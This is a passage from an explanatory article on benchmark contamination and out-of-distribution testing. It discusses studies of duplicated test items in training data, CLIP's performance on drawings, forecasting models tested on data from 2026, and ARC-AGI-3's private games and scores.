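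Copies had an effect long before accuracy showed it. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct solutions, which is high when a model finds them improbable. They fitted the usual formula for how loss falls with computation $C$,

$$L(C) = E + C_0\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $E$ is the loss that would remain after unlimited computation. Without copies, $E$ was about 3.59. With a single copy in the training data, almost every model already had a lower loss than that.

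If the extrapolated limit is taken literally, training on one copy of the test helped more than unlimited training on clean text would. The limit's exact value is uncertain because it is based on five model sizes with one training run each. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

The effect of the copies also depends on the rest of training. Longer training on fresh text lowered the test loss of clean models but raised that of heavily contaminated ones, presumably because the copies became a smaller share of the training data. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems helped models that had seen fewer than 10 copies and hurt those that had seen more, because they partly forgot the memorised solutions.

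The way an evaluator samples answers from a model can also hide contamination. A language model's temperature setting controls how often it picks a less probable next word. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved accuracy for models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test data, but cut it by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated models. A single improbable word can make a model lose track of a memorised solution, and longer solutions give more chances for this.

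These results agree with the small effects in CLIP's overlap analysis, but the two situations are quite different. CLIP went through its training data 32 times, so it processed every picture at least 32 times. It also only has to pick a class from a list, which should take less memorisation than reproducing a long solution. However, many of its duplicates came without the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, so ten copies might not be harmless in a model thousands of times larger.

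### The same problem in other words

A language model's training data can also include a test problem in a different form. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call this a semantic duplicate. A training item counts as one if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. One language model's training data contained a program that does the same job using different variable names and a different method, and the two have very little text in common.

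Finding such pairs requires access to the training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues used Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. They took a random 1% of the pre-training text and all the data from later training, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used an embedding model to turn each passage and test problem into a vector, then looked for the passages whose vectors were most similar to each problem's. Another language model judged up to 100 candidates per problem from each of five datasets, and a stronger one rechecked the accepted pairs.

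Every problem in MBPP had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Olmo's developers had already filtered the data to remove test items, but such filters mostly detect shared strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicate pairs they had found. The best one removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and none removed more than 0.3% of the MBPP pairs.

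Spiesberger and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some real duplicates. But the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that people had labelled as different. A problem counts as contaminated if the judge accepts just one of its many candidates as a duplicate. With 100 independent candidates and a false-positive rate of only 1%, a problem with no real duplicates would still be counted as contaminated 63% of the time. The second judge was meant to reduce this risk. The CodeForces figure is less certain than the MBPP result, which is fairly safe because about 40% of the candidates sampled for those problems were duplicates.

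To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three tests in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, using either exact copies or altered versions. The tests included MuSR, which contains reasoning problems in the form of stories, and ZebraLogic, which contains logic puzzles. The researchers also tried a related test each time to see whether any improvement carried over.

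| Test and starting accuracy | Fine-tuned on | Duplicated half | Other half | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, 66.0% | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, 66.0% | Altered versions | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28.3%, 28–30% |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9% | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9% | Altered versions | 28–39% | 28–37% | 50.1%, 49–51% |
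| MBPP, 46.4% | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP, 46.4% | Altered versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so the model must have learned how to solve that kind of problem, not simply memorised answers. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation when it fails to carry over to related tests. It falls between contamination and domain familiarity, because the model has seen equivalents of some test items and also does better on others.

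The evidence that the learning was shallow is weaker. On the test paired with MuSR, Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing both before and after training, so that test could hardly have detected an improvement. The test paired with ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, consists of science questions. Training on altered versions of MBPP problems raised the score on a second programming test by almost 12 points, which looks like an ordinary gain in programming skill.

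The fine-tuning examples also included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the gain may come from imitating that reasoning, since examples written by a better model produced larger gains. Fine-tuning on training passages that were similar but not equivalent to the test problems gave no real improvement on MuSR or MBPP, so broad similarity of topic was not enough to raise scores.

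Olmo 3's training data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, so the model had already seen many puzzles in the "other half". Olmo's developers have since corrected the error.

Spiesberger and colleagues then tried a more realistic dose. Among the 0.1% of training items most similar to an MBPP problem, about 40% were duplicates, which suggests a rate of

$$0.001 \times 0.4 = 0.0004,$$

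or 4 duplicates per problem in every 10,000 training items. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples each, including four altered versions of every problem in one half of MuSR. Accuracy on the other half ended up 10 to 11 points higher than after fine-tuning on clean data. For the Olmo model, part of that gap arose because the clean version got worse during training.

The share of test-like problems in the experiment's training data is realistic for MBPP, whose problems are common programming exercises, but it may be too high for more unusual tests. MuSR-like problems made up 5% of the training examples, although Spiesberger and colleagues found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched.

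Most outsiders can't search a company's training data, so they have to look for signs of memorization in the model itself. Rewording the problems weakens those signs. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, gave Qwen2.5-Math, an open mathematics model, only the first 40% of each MATH problem. Given 16 attempts per problem, it answered 38.6% of the problems correctly at least once, which suggests that it remembered many of them. The figure fell to 19.1% when the problems were reworded.

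Lan and colleagues propose a different check, in which the model must answer without writing out any reasoning. They compare its accuracy on the original problems with its accuracy on versions that have new numbers and wording. A model that has memorised a link from question to answer should do much better on the originals. The method works best for numerical problems, which are easy to alter without changing their difficulty.

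### How often a concept appears

Training data can help even if it contains nothing equivalent to a test item. A model trained on 100,000 captioned pictures of dogs will probably recognise a new dog more reliably than a model trained on 100.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, tested whether models perform better on concepts that appear more often in training data. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 sets of test tasks and counted how often each appeared in five training collections, the largest of which had about 400 million image-caption pairs. A pair counted only if a program found the concept's name in the caption and an image-tagging model found the concept in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text.

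Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. For classification,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f,$$

where $f$ is the number of matching pairs and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model. Every tenfold increase in $f$ adds the same number of points. If $b$ were 10 points and a model scored 40% on a concept with 1,000 pairs, it would need 10,000 pairs to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%.

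A common concept is also more likely to have near-copies of its test images in the training data, which might explain the trend. Udandarao and colleagues therefore removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and trained a new CLIP model on the rest. Its accuracy fell considerably, but the straight-line relation remained, and also appeared in models trained only on computer-generated pictures and captions.

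This rules out close copies as the whole explanation, but it doesn't prove that frequency causes the accuracy, because rare concepts may be harder to recognize for other reasons. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the worm snake and the tropical kingbird, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. The tropical kingbird is rare in web data, but it also looks a lot like other kingbirds. A direct test would change the number of training pictures of one concept and keep everything else the same. The published curves average over groups of concepts, so they don't show how far individual concepts fall from the line.

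Udandarao and colleagues conclude that such results are not "zero-shot" generalisation, because the concepts appeared in the training data. That is true in the original sense of the term, but Radford and colleagues claimed only that CLIP could handle unseen datasets.

Counting how often a concept appears in the training data also leaves out what the pictures look like. A count of "pictures of a seven" would mix typed digits with handwritten ones, which CLIP recognises much less accurately. Such counts don't show whether a model can recognise a familiar object in an unfamiliar style, and two related experiments that tested this with drawings had different results.

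### Removing the closest images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2023 that CLIP correctly classified 35% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings that had no close counterpart in its training data, and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate there. Similarity may not explain the whole gap, because drawings of common objects are more likely to have counterparts and may also be easier to recognise. To find out how much the similar images contributed, the researchers retrained CLIP without them.

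They had to decide how similar was too similar, and they used ImageNet's training photographs as the standard. Networks trained on those photographs usually do badly on drawings, so people regard ImageNet-Sketch as a hard test for them. For each test drawing $t$, the researchers found its highest similarity to any ImageNet training image,

$$m(t) = \max_{x \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, x),$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of CLIP features. They then deleted every LAION image $x$ with $s(t,x) > m(t)$ for some drawing $t$. After that, no web image was closer to a test drawing than ImageNet's closest photograph was.

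They started with about 201 million images from ImageNet's training set and LAION with its internal duplicates removed. ImageNet-R in the table is a test set of paintings, cartoons and other artistic depictions of ImageNet's classes.

| Removed before training | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| Images too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
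| Images too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| Images too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

Removing the training images most similar to the test images lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.4 on ImageNet-R. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect a network trained only on ImageNet that scores 68% on ImageNet to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, based on the usual relation between the two tests. CLIP still scored 44.78% on ImageNet-Sketch after the removal, about 30 points more.

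The effect was even smaller on ordinary photographs. For ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects, only 266,000 training images had to be removed, and accuracy fell from 43.99% to 43.73%.

This is strong evidence that near-copies were not the main reason for CLIP's success with drawings. But the procedure only matches the two training sets on how similar their closest image is to each test drawing. LAION could still contain thousands of drawings just below the similarity limit, where ImageNet had one photograph at the limit and no other similar images. A sketch of a cat could also stay in the training data when the test contained a sketch of a dog. The 2023 paper acknowledges this and does not claim to have measured performance on a style the model had never seen.

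### Removing every drawing

Several of the same researchers ran that test the following year and published it as *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They first had to separate photographs from drawings in a web collection of 200 million images. They labelled 19,000 of these images by hand. Pictures with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, counted as renditions. Images that mixed the two went into a third group.

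They trained classifiers on most of these labels and set them to accept an image only at high confidence, so that about 98% of the accepted images were classified correctly. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They then trained small CLIP models on equal-sized sets of images and tested them on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions. Because some of the rendition tests contained ordinary photographs, they also made cleaned versions of the tests.

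| 57 million training images | Photographs | Renditions | Renditions, cleaned tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.88% | 21.98% | 17.81% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.62% | 40.66% | 39.58% |

All three models did about equally well on photographs. On renditions, the model trained only on natural images scored about half as high as the others, and less than half as high on the cleaned tests. The random sample also contained many of the doubtful images, which might have helped the model trained on it. But the mixture in the middle row contained none of them, and the model trained on it scored about the same, so the renditions themselves must account for nearly all of the difference.

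Training on more photographs did not close the gap. On most of the cleaned rendition tests, the natural-only model reached around 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on a random sample of the same size. This ratio barely changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

Part of the remaining 17.81% may also come from similar training data. If 2% of the "natural" images were wrongly classified, more than a million could have been renditions or mixed pictures. Relatively few renditions can have a large effect, since the random sample held perhaps 5 to 8 million of them and did about as well as the mixture with 13 million.

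### Why the two experiments disagree

Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied the 2024 classifier to the training data that remained after the broadest removal in the 2023 experiment. At least 6.4% of the images were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before any removal. The 2023 model had therefore trained on millions of drawings and paintings, though not on those most similar to the test images.

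Suppose the test image is a sketch of a dog. After the 2023 removal, a model could still learn what dogs look like from photographs and use sketches of cats and horses to learn how fur, legs and ears are drawn, but it had to combine the two. After the 2024 removal, it had only the photographs, with no examples of how a few black lines can represent an animal. The 2023 experiment measures how well CLIP combines a familiar object with a familiar style, while the 2024 experiment measures how well it recognizes objects in a style that is almost entirely new to it.

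A small drop in the first case is therefore consistent with a large drop in the second. The two drops cannot be compared directly because the experiments used different amounts of data and different tests. The 2023 training data also included ImageNet's photographs, which raised accuracy on ordinary pictures.

The 2023 result supports the claim that CLIP does more than match test drawings with near-copies from its training data. It does not support the stronger claim, common in earlier work, that CLIP's ImageNet-Sketch score shows it can handle unseen styles. The 2024 result shows that a large part of CLIP's ability to recognize drawings came from having seen drawings in training.

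The 2024 paper's further claim that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation to new domains is too strong if it means that nothing transfers. A score of 17.81% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, even if some drawings slipped through the filter. In that study, models with more natural images in training also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. Training on photographs evidently helps a model with drawings, but training on a small number of drawings helps much more.

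How far this applies to current models is less certain. The models in the 2024 experiment were all small by today's standards and trained on at most 57 million images. The researchers expect the same pattern at larger scales because the gap stayed stable across training sets that varied more than tenfold in size. They also expect it in other domains, but they tested only photographs against renditions, which people can usually tell apart by eye. For a shift such as a new hospital scanner, a developer might not be able to tell which training images belong to the target domain, and so could not remove them.

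## How can a test distribution be kept unseen?

An evaluator who can't remove a domain from a model's training data can use test material that the training could not have included. The material might be newer than the model, generated by a program, or kept secret by its authors. Each of these prevents the model from recalling the answers, but the model may still have trained on a lot of similar data.

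### Testing on later data

Forecasting suits a temporal hold-out because the evaluator only has to wait for new values to be recorded. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tested 13 forecasting methods on values recorded from 1 January 2026 onwards. They report that all six pre-trained models were released before that date, so none could have trained on the values it had to predict.

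In this field, "zero-shot" means that the model's weights don't change for the new series, though the model still receives the series' past values. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAID* that without past values, such as for a product that has just gone on sale, these models fall back on a global average or produce noise. A description of the product may not make up for the missing history. Two versions of Amazon's Echo Dot speaker had nearly identical descriptions, but one sold 112 times as many units a week as the other.

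The six pre-trained models were three from Amazon's Chronos family, two versions of Google's TimesFM, and Salesforce's Moirai 2. Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared them with four classical methods, which fit a fairly simple formula to each series. The simplest, the seasonal naive forecast, repeats the values from the last cycle, so next Monday's forecast is last Monday's value. Three other methods, including two neural networks, were not zero-shot because they were trained on the past values of the series in each group.

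The error measure was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). For a series with known values $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and forecasts $\hat{y}$ for the next $H$ steps,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|},$$

where $m$ is the length of a cycle, such as 7 for daily data. The top is the average error of the forecast. The bottom is the average error that the seasonal naive rule would have made on the known values. If that rule was wrong by 200 page views a day in the past and a new forecast is wrong by 140, the MASE is 0.7. The division makes it possible to compare a page with a million readers and a page with fifty.

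For each type of method, the table gives the lowest average MASE that any single method achieved. The last column compares the pre-trained models with the classical methods.

| Group | Series | Classical | Trained on the group | Pre-trained | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 | 25.8% |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 | 28.4% |
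| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 | 16.9% |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 | 12.5% |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 | 12.6% |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 | −10.6% |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 | Not significant |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the 13 methods on every series and chose the winners by average rank, because a few odd series can dominate an average of the errors. One Danish electricity series, for example, was zero almost throughout, which made the denominator of MASE tiny. Before they excluded it, this one series raised the neural networks' average MASE for the whole group to about a million.

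By this measure, pre-trained models did best on five groups: weather, air quality and all three sets of Wikipedia page views. Theta, a classical method from 2000, beat them on electricity, though the gap was small enough to be chance. On exchange rates, the test showed no difference between any of the 13 methods, including the seasonal naive forecast. That fits a long record of failed attempts to predict exchange rates, although 29 series may have been too few to detect a small advantage.

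The 28% gain on weekly page views is less impressive than it sounds. The best pre-trained model, TimesFM 3, had an error only about 11% lower than a neural network trained on the same weekly series, which had a MASE of 1.202. The classical methods also ran with a cycle length of 1 instead of 52 weeks, because searching for yearly patterns with one of them used up the computer's memory. They therefore couldn't account for yearly patterns, such as the rise in interest in a page about Easter every spring. The short cycle length can't explain the gain on daily page views, where the cycle length was a sensible 7 days and TimesFM 3 had an error about 21% lower than the best network trained on the group.

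The pre-trained models' forecasts were also too confident. Each model gave ranges that should contain the true value 80% of the time. On average over the seven groups, every pre-trained model's ranges contained it less often, and Moirai 2's only about 71% of the time. Theta's ranges were too wide and contained it about 89% of the time. A shop that uses the forecast to decide how much stock to hold might prefer Theta despite its larger errors.

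### Did TimesFM do well because it knew Wikipedia?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first looked for a property of the series that would explain where pre-training helped. They measured how strongly each series repeats and how irregular it is, but neither property matched the pattern of gains. For instance, page views and exchange rates were about equally irregular, but the pre-trained models had a large advantage on one and none on the other.

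The training data was a better explanation. According to TimesFM's developers, most of it consisted of Wikipedia page views, about 100 billion time points ending in late 2023. The test used page views from 2026, so the values were new, but the kind of data was the same, and people presumably still read Wikipedia in much the same way.

To test this explanation, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pre-trained models against one another on identical series. On Wikipedia, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on average. On the other four domains, they ranked 0.09 places better. If $r$ is the average rank and a lower rank is better, the comparison is

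$$\big(r_{\text{TimesFM}} - r_{\text{Chronos}}\big)_{\text{Wikipedia}} - \big(r_{\text{TimesFM}} - r_{\text{Chronos}}\big)_{\text{other}} = -0.53 - (-0.09) = -0.44.$$

Both model families forecast the same series, so subtracting one family's rank from the other's removes the effect of some series being harder than others. Subtracting the same difference for the other domains removes any general superiority of TimesFM, leaving an advantage specific to Wikipedia.

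The effect is small. If we pick one Wikipedia series and one non-Wikipedia series at random, TimesFM's advantage is larger on the Wikipedia series about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. By the usual significance test, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test treats all 2,254 series as independent, even though nearby cities have similar weather.

A more serious problem is that the two families differ in more than their training data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that no property of the series can explain the result, but one could if it affects the two families' designs differently. For example, Wikipedia page views jump when someone dies or a film comes out. If TimesFM's design handles such jumps better, TimesFM would do especially well on Wikipedia even if it had never trained on page views.

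The published ranks allow a rough check, because the air-quality series are also full of spikes. The table averages the ranks within each family for each group. A positive number means the TimesFM models ranked better. Some numbers are larger than 0.53 because these ranks run from 1 to 13 instead of 1 to 6.

| Group | TimesFM against all three Chronos models | TimesFM against Chronos-2 alone |
|---|---|---|
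| Wikipedia, daily | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Wikipedia, monthly | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Air quality | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Weather | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Electricity | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Exchange rates | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Compared with the average of the three Chronos models, TimesFM had a slightly larger advantage on air quality than on monthly page views, which fits the idea that its design suits spiky series. But two of those models were weaker than Chronos-2 in every group, and TimesFM beat Chronos-2 only on daily and weekly page views, as expected if it benefited from having trained on page views. TimesFM did not beat Chronos-2 on monthly page views, which fits this explanation less well because it had trained on those too, though the monthly test covered only eight values per series.

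The study also doesn't establish that the Chronos models had never trained on page views. If they had, it compared more familiar data with less familiar data. Familiarity also doesn't always make pre-trained models more accurate than other methods. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that a well-known set of electricity data from 2016 to 2018 is in every pre-training collection, yet the pre-trained models did not beat Theta on electricity.

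Familiarity with Wikipedia is therefore a plausible cause of part of TimesFM's advantage, but the evidence comes from one domain and one model family, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the link an association. Whatever the size of the effect, a temporal hold-out can exclude memorised values without introducing any domain shift, because data recorded later can come from almost the same distribution as the training data. The same would be true of a digit reader tested on photographs of house numbers taken next year.

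### Holding out a domain

A domain hold-out requires more information, because the evaluator has to know that the training set lacks a whole kind of data. Such data are hard to find for forecasting. In 2025, Meyer and colleagues audited the datasets behind published forecasting models. According to Moghadasi and Ghaderi's summary of the audit, only a small minority of the datasets in circulation had never appeared in any model's training data. A test on any of the other datasets may be contaminated for some models but not others.

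Meyer and colleagues also showed that such leaks can inflate results, but they did not measure how much leaks had inflated the results of any released model. They called for tests on continuously published data from after a model's release, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi built such a test. A search for copies would find no problem with it, even for a model trained on 100 billion earlier page views, because none of the 2026 values were in any training set.

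Some researchers build their own datasets instead of using the usual archives. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection*, made forecasts with ordinary language models by writing each series as text, so that 22, 25 and 28 become "2 2, 2 5, 2 8". Because a language model might have memorised a well-known series in this form, they built two new datasets that, they say, lie outside the training data of every model they used. Their method, which adds random noise to the past values before converting them to text, improved forecasts on these datasets too. The benefit therefore did not depend on memorised series, though the new datasets may still have come from familiar domains.

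Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a benchmark that sorts its domains by whether each model's training data included them. An evaluator could then compare a model's results on familiar and unfamiliar domains. The comparison requires developers to disclose their training data, but most forecasting developers publish only a summary. The experiment that retrained CLIP without drawings avoided this problem by using a training set built for the purpose, but this approach is too expensive for the largest models.

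Keeping a test domain unseen also requires deciding where one domain ends and another begins. Hourly electricity use and hourly temperature come from different instruments, but both follow a daily cycle, so a model trained on temperatures has already learned something about electricity use. Easily obtained data are also a poor source of unfamiliar domains, because model developers can obtain them too.

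### Generating the test

A program can produce test items that nobody has ever recorded. For example, it could generate a series from the rule

$$y_t = a \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{7}\right) + bt + \epsilon_t,$$

with random values for the size of the weekly cycle $a$, the trend $b$ and the noise $\epsilon_t$. The resulting numbers will almost certainly not be in any training set. But a weekly cycle with a trend is one of the most common patterns in real data, so a good forecast would show only that the model can recognise it in new numbers. New items do not make a new distribution.

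A rule for distorting test images has to be unusual to create a shift. The distortions in ImageNet-C, such as blur and noise, are a weak choice for web-trained models because many web images are already blurred or noisy. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for such models, instead uses distortions designed to be rare on the web. If a model recognises objects despite one of these distortions, training on similar images is a less likely explanation than it would be for blur.

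A distortion can also be unfamiliar because it destroys the picture. A model that fails on an unreadable image has not shown a weakness in handling new domains. Testing people on the same images helps separate the two cases, and *LAION-C* includes a study with student volunteers in a psychophysics laboratory. If people can recognise an object that a model can't, the picture must contain enough information for the task.

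A distortion may not stay unseen once it is published. The *LAION-C* images and evaluation code are public, so a developer could train on the images or apply the same distortions to millions of other pictures. A later model's score would then no longer measure how well it handles unseen distortions, even if the test had not changed.

Experiments are needed to determine whether success on an artificial shift predicts success on a natural one. ZDDA and the method that gained 66 points on Colored MNIST are discouraging examples, since both gained much less on natural shifts.

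An evaluator could check a particular distortion by testing many models on it and on a natural shift, such as pictures from a new hospital scanner. Comparing the raw scores would be misleading, because a better model usually does better on everything. It would be more informative to compare how much each model loses,

$$d(f) = a_{\text{original}}(f) - a_{\text{shifted}}(f),$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the original or shifted pictures. If the models with small losses on the distortion also had small losses on the scanner pictures, the distortion would be a useful stand-in for that scanner. It might still be useless for predicting performance on night scenes.

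### Private games with no instructions

The ARC-AGI benchmarks rely on secrecy as well as novelty. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and an annual competition, scores systems on puzzles that it doesn't publish. In the first two versions, a system saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned the first grid in each pair into the second.

Models became familiar with the type of puzzle even though the test puzzles were secret. In its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says that a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. With millions of such puzzles, a private one will probably resemble something in the training data. The Foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, by accident or on purpose. In one run, Google's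 Gemini 3 received only numbers but wrote about green and magenta squares, using the benchmark's colour code, which the prompt never mentioned.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. The prompt tells the model only that it is playing a game and should win, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

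The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". The games do rely on some basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can collide. The designers also compared the games with one another. They regarded two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of the two separate solutions.

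The 25 public games serve only as a demonstration. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 are fully private, for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics by design. This is an attempt at a domain hold-out within a family of games, so training on the public set should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

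### The human baseline

Ten members of the public tried each game, without instructions or previous practice on it. The designers considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten completed every level. The Foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games refers to this threshold, and does not mean that a typical person solves all of them.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For a level that people finish in $h$ actions and a model finishes in $a$, the score is

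$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap on the credit for beating people. A model that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more than earlier ones, and unfinished levels score zero. Thinking is free, because only actions that affect the game count.

$h$ is roughly the median among people who finished the level, so those who gave up don't affect it. An overall score of 100% therefore means that a model was about as efficient as a typical successful player. A score of 70% is harder to interpret because it could come from a model that finished every level with about 20% more actions than people, or from one that was as efficient as people on most levels and failed on others.

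### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that its successor, Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored below 1%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reported a score of 62.7% in September, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results from December.

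| Model | Date of report | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two setups differ mainly in what a model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The developer's setup also keeps the model's internal reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. Neither setup involves retraining. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the two settings turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the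 standard setup.

Some failures in the standard setup were therefore failures of memory, so a low score there is weak evidence that a model can't work out unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, with its developer's setup, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state.

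An agent can do something similar with ordinary files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open language model that tries a few actions at a time and writes down which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, with no internet access and no training on the test games. It adapts to a new game only through its notes and its context.

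### What secrecy protects

ARC Prize wrote that the hidden games "can't be memorized" when it awarded a prize for open-source systems earlier in the year. That is true of the individual games as long as they stay hidden. The semi-private games are more exposed because testing a commercial model means sending them to the developer's servers, and the Foundation acknowledges a small risk of leaks. The scores in the table for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.6 come from the semi-private set.

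The competition is safer in this respect, since teams submit systems that can run offline and the Foundation tests them on the fully private games. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, which a leak can't easily explain. But the teams knew what kind of test they were preparing for and built their systems for it, so the result is weaker evidence of how a model would cope with an unexpected kind of task.

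The Foundation tries to exclude such preparation from its official leaderboard because it saw before the launch that software can capture the right strategy for some games and be useless for others. Researchers had built supporting software for a model after seeing only three of the public games. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but the score stayed at 0% on another.

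The official leaderboard can't rule out preparation during a model's training. The public games have been available since March, and a developer could generate thousands of similar ones, as the Foundation suspects developers did with the earlier puzzles. OpenAI's training data are private, so outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-6 Astra's improvement came from such practice rather than better general reasoning. The private games have different mechanics, which makes pure practice a less likely explanation, but practice in exploring a game with no instructions could help with all of them. A perfect score on one family of games also can't establish how robust the model's ability to build models of new worlds is. The critic Gary Marcus, who called the model impressive, said this was the key question (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*).

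### Problems nobody had solved

An open problem in mathematics offers a different kind of protection, since a model can't recall a proof that doesn't exist. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proofs on his blog that month. The statement implies that no method can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only moderately with the table's size. Both proofs come with versions that a computer can check.

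OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. These proofs can't have come from a leaked answer key, so they are stronger evidence against simple recall than any score on a benchmark with known answers.

Open problems such as VP ≠ VNP are much weaker evidence about unseen domains. In ARC-AGI-3, the model has never seen the question. The VP ≠ VNP question, however, had been public for decades, and mathematicians had published partial results, related theorems and explanations of why certain approaches fail. A model trained on that literature had to find a new combination of steps, possibly including some new ideas, but its training data already covered the domain's language and tools thoroughly.

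Benchmark results also include the tasks a model failed, whereas developers usually announce only the open problems their models solved. Readers can't calculate an accuracy from those successes without knowing how many problems a system attempted, how long it worked and how much people helped. A person working with a model produced the Riemann hypothesis proof, so it is evidence of what the two can do together.

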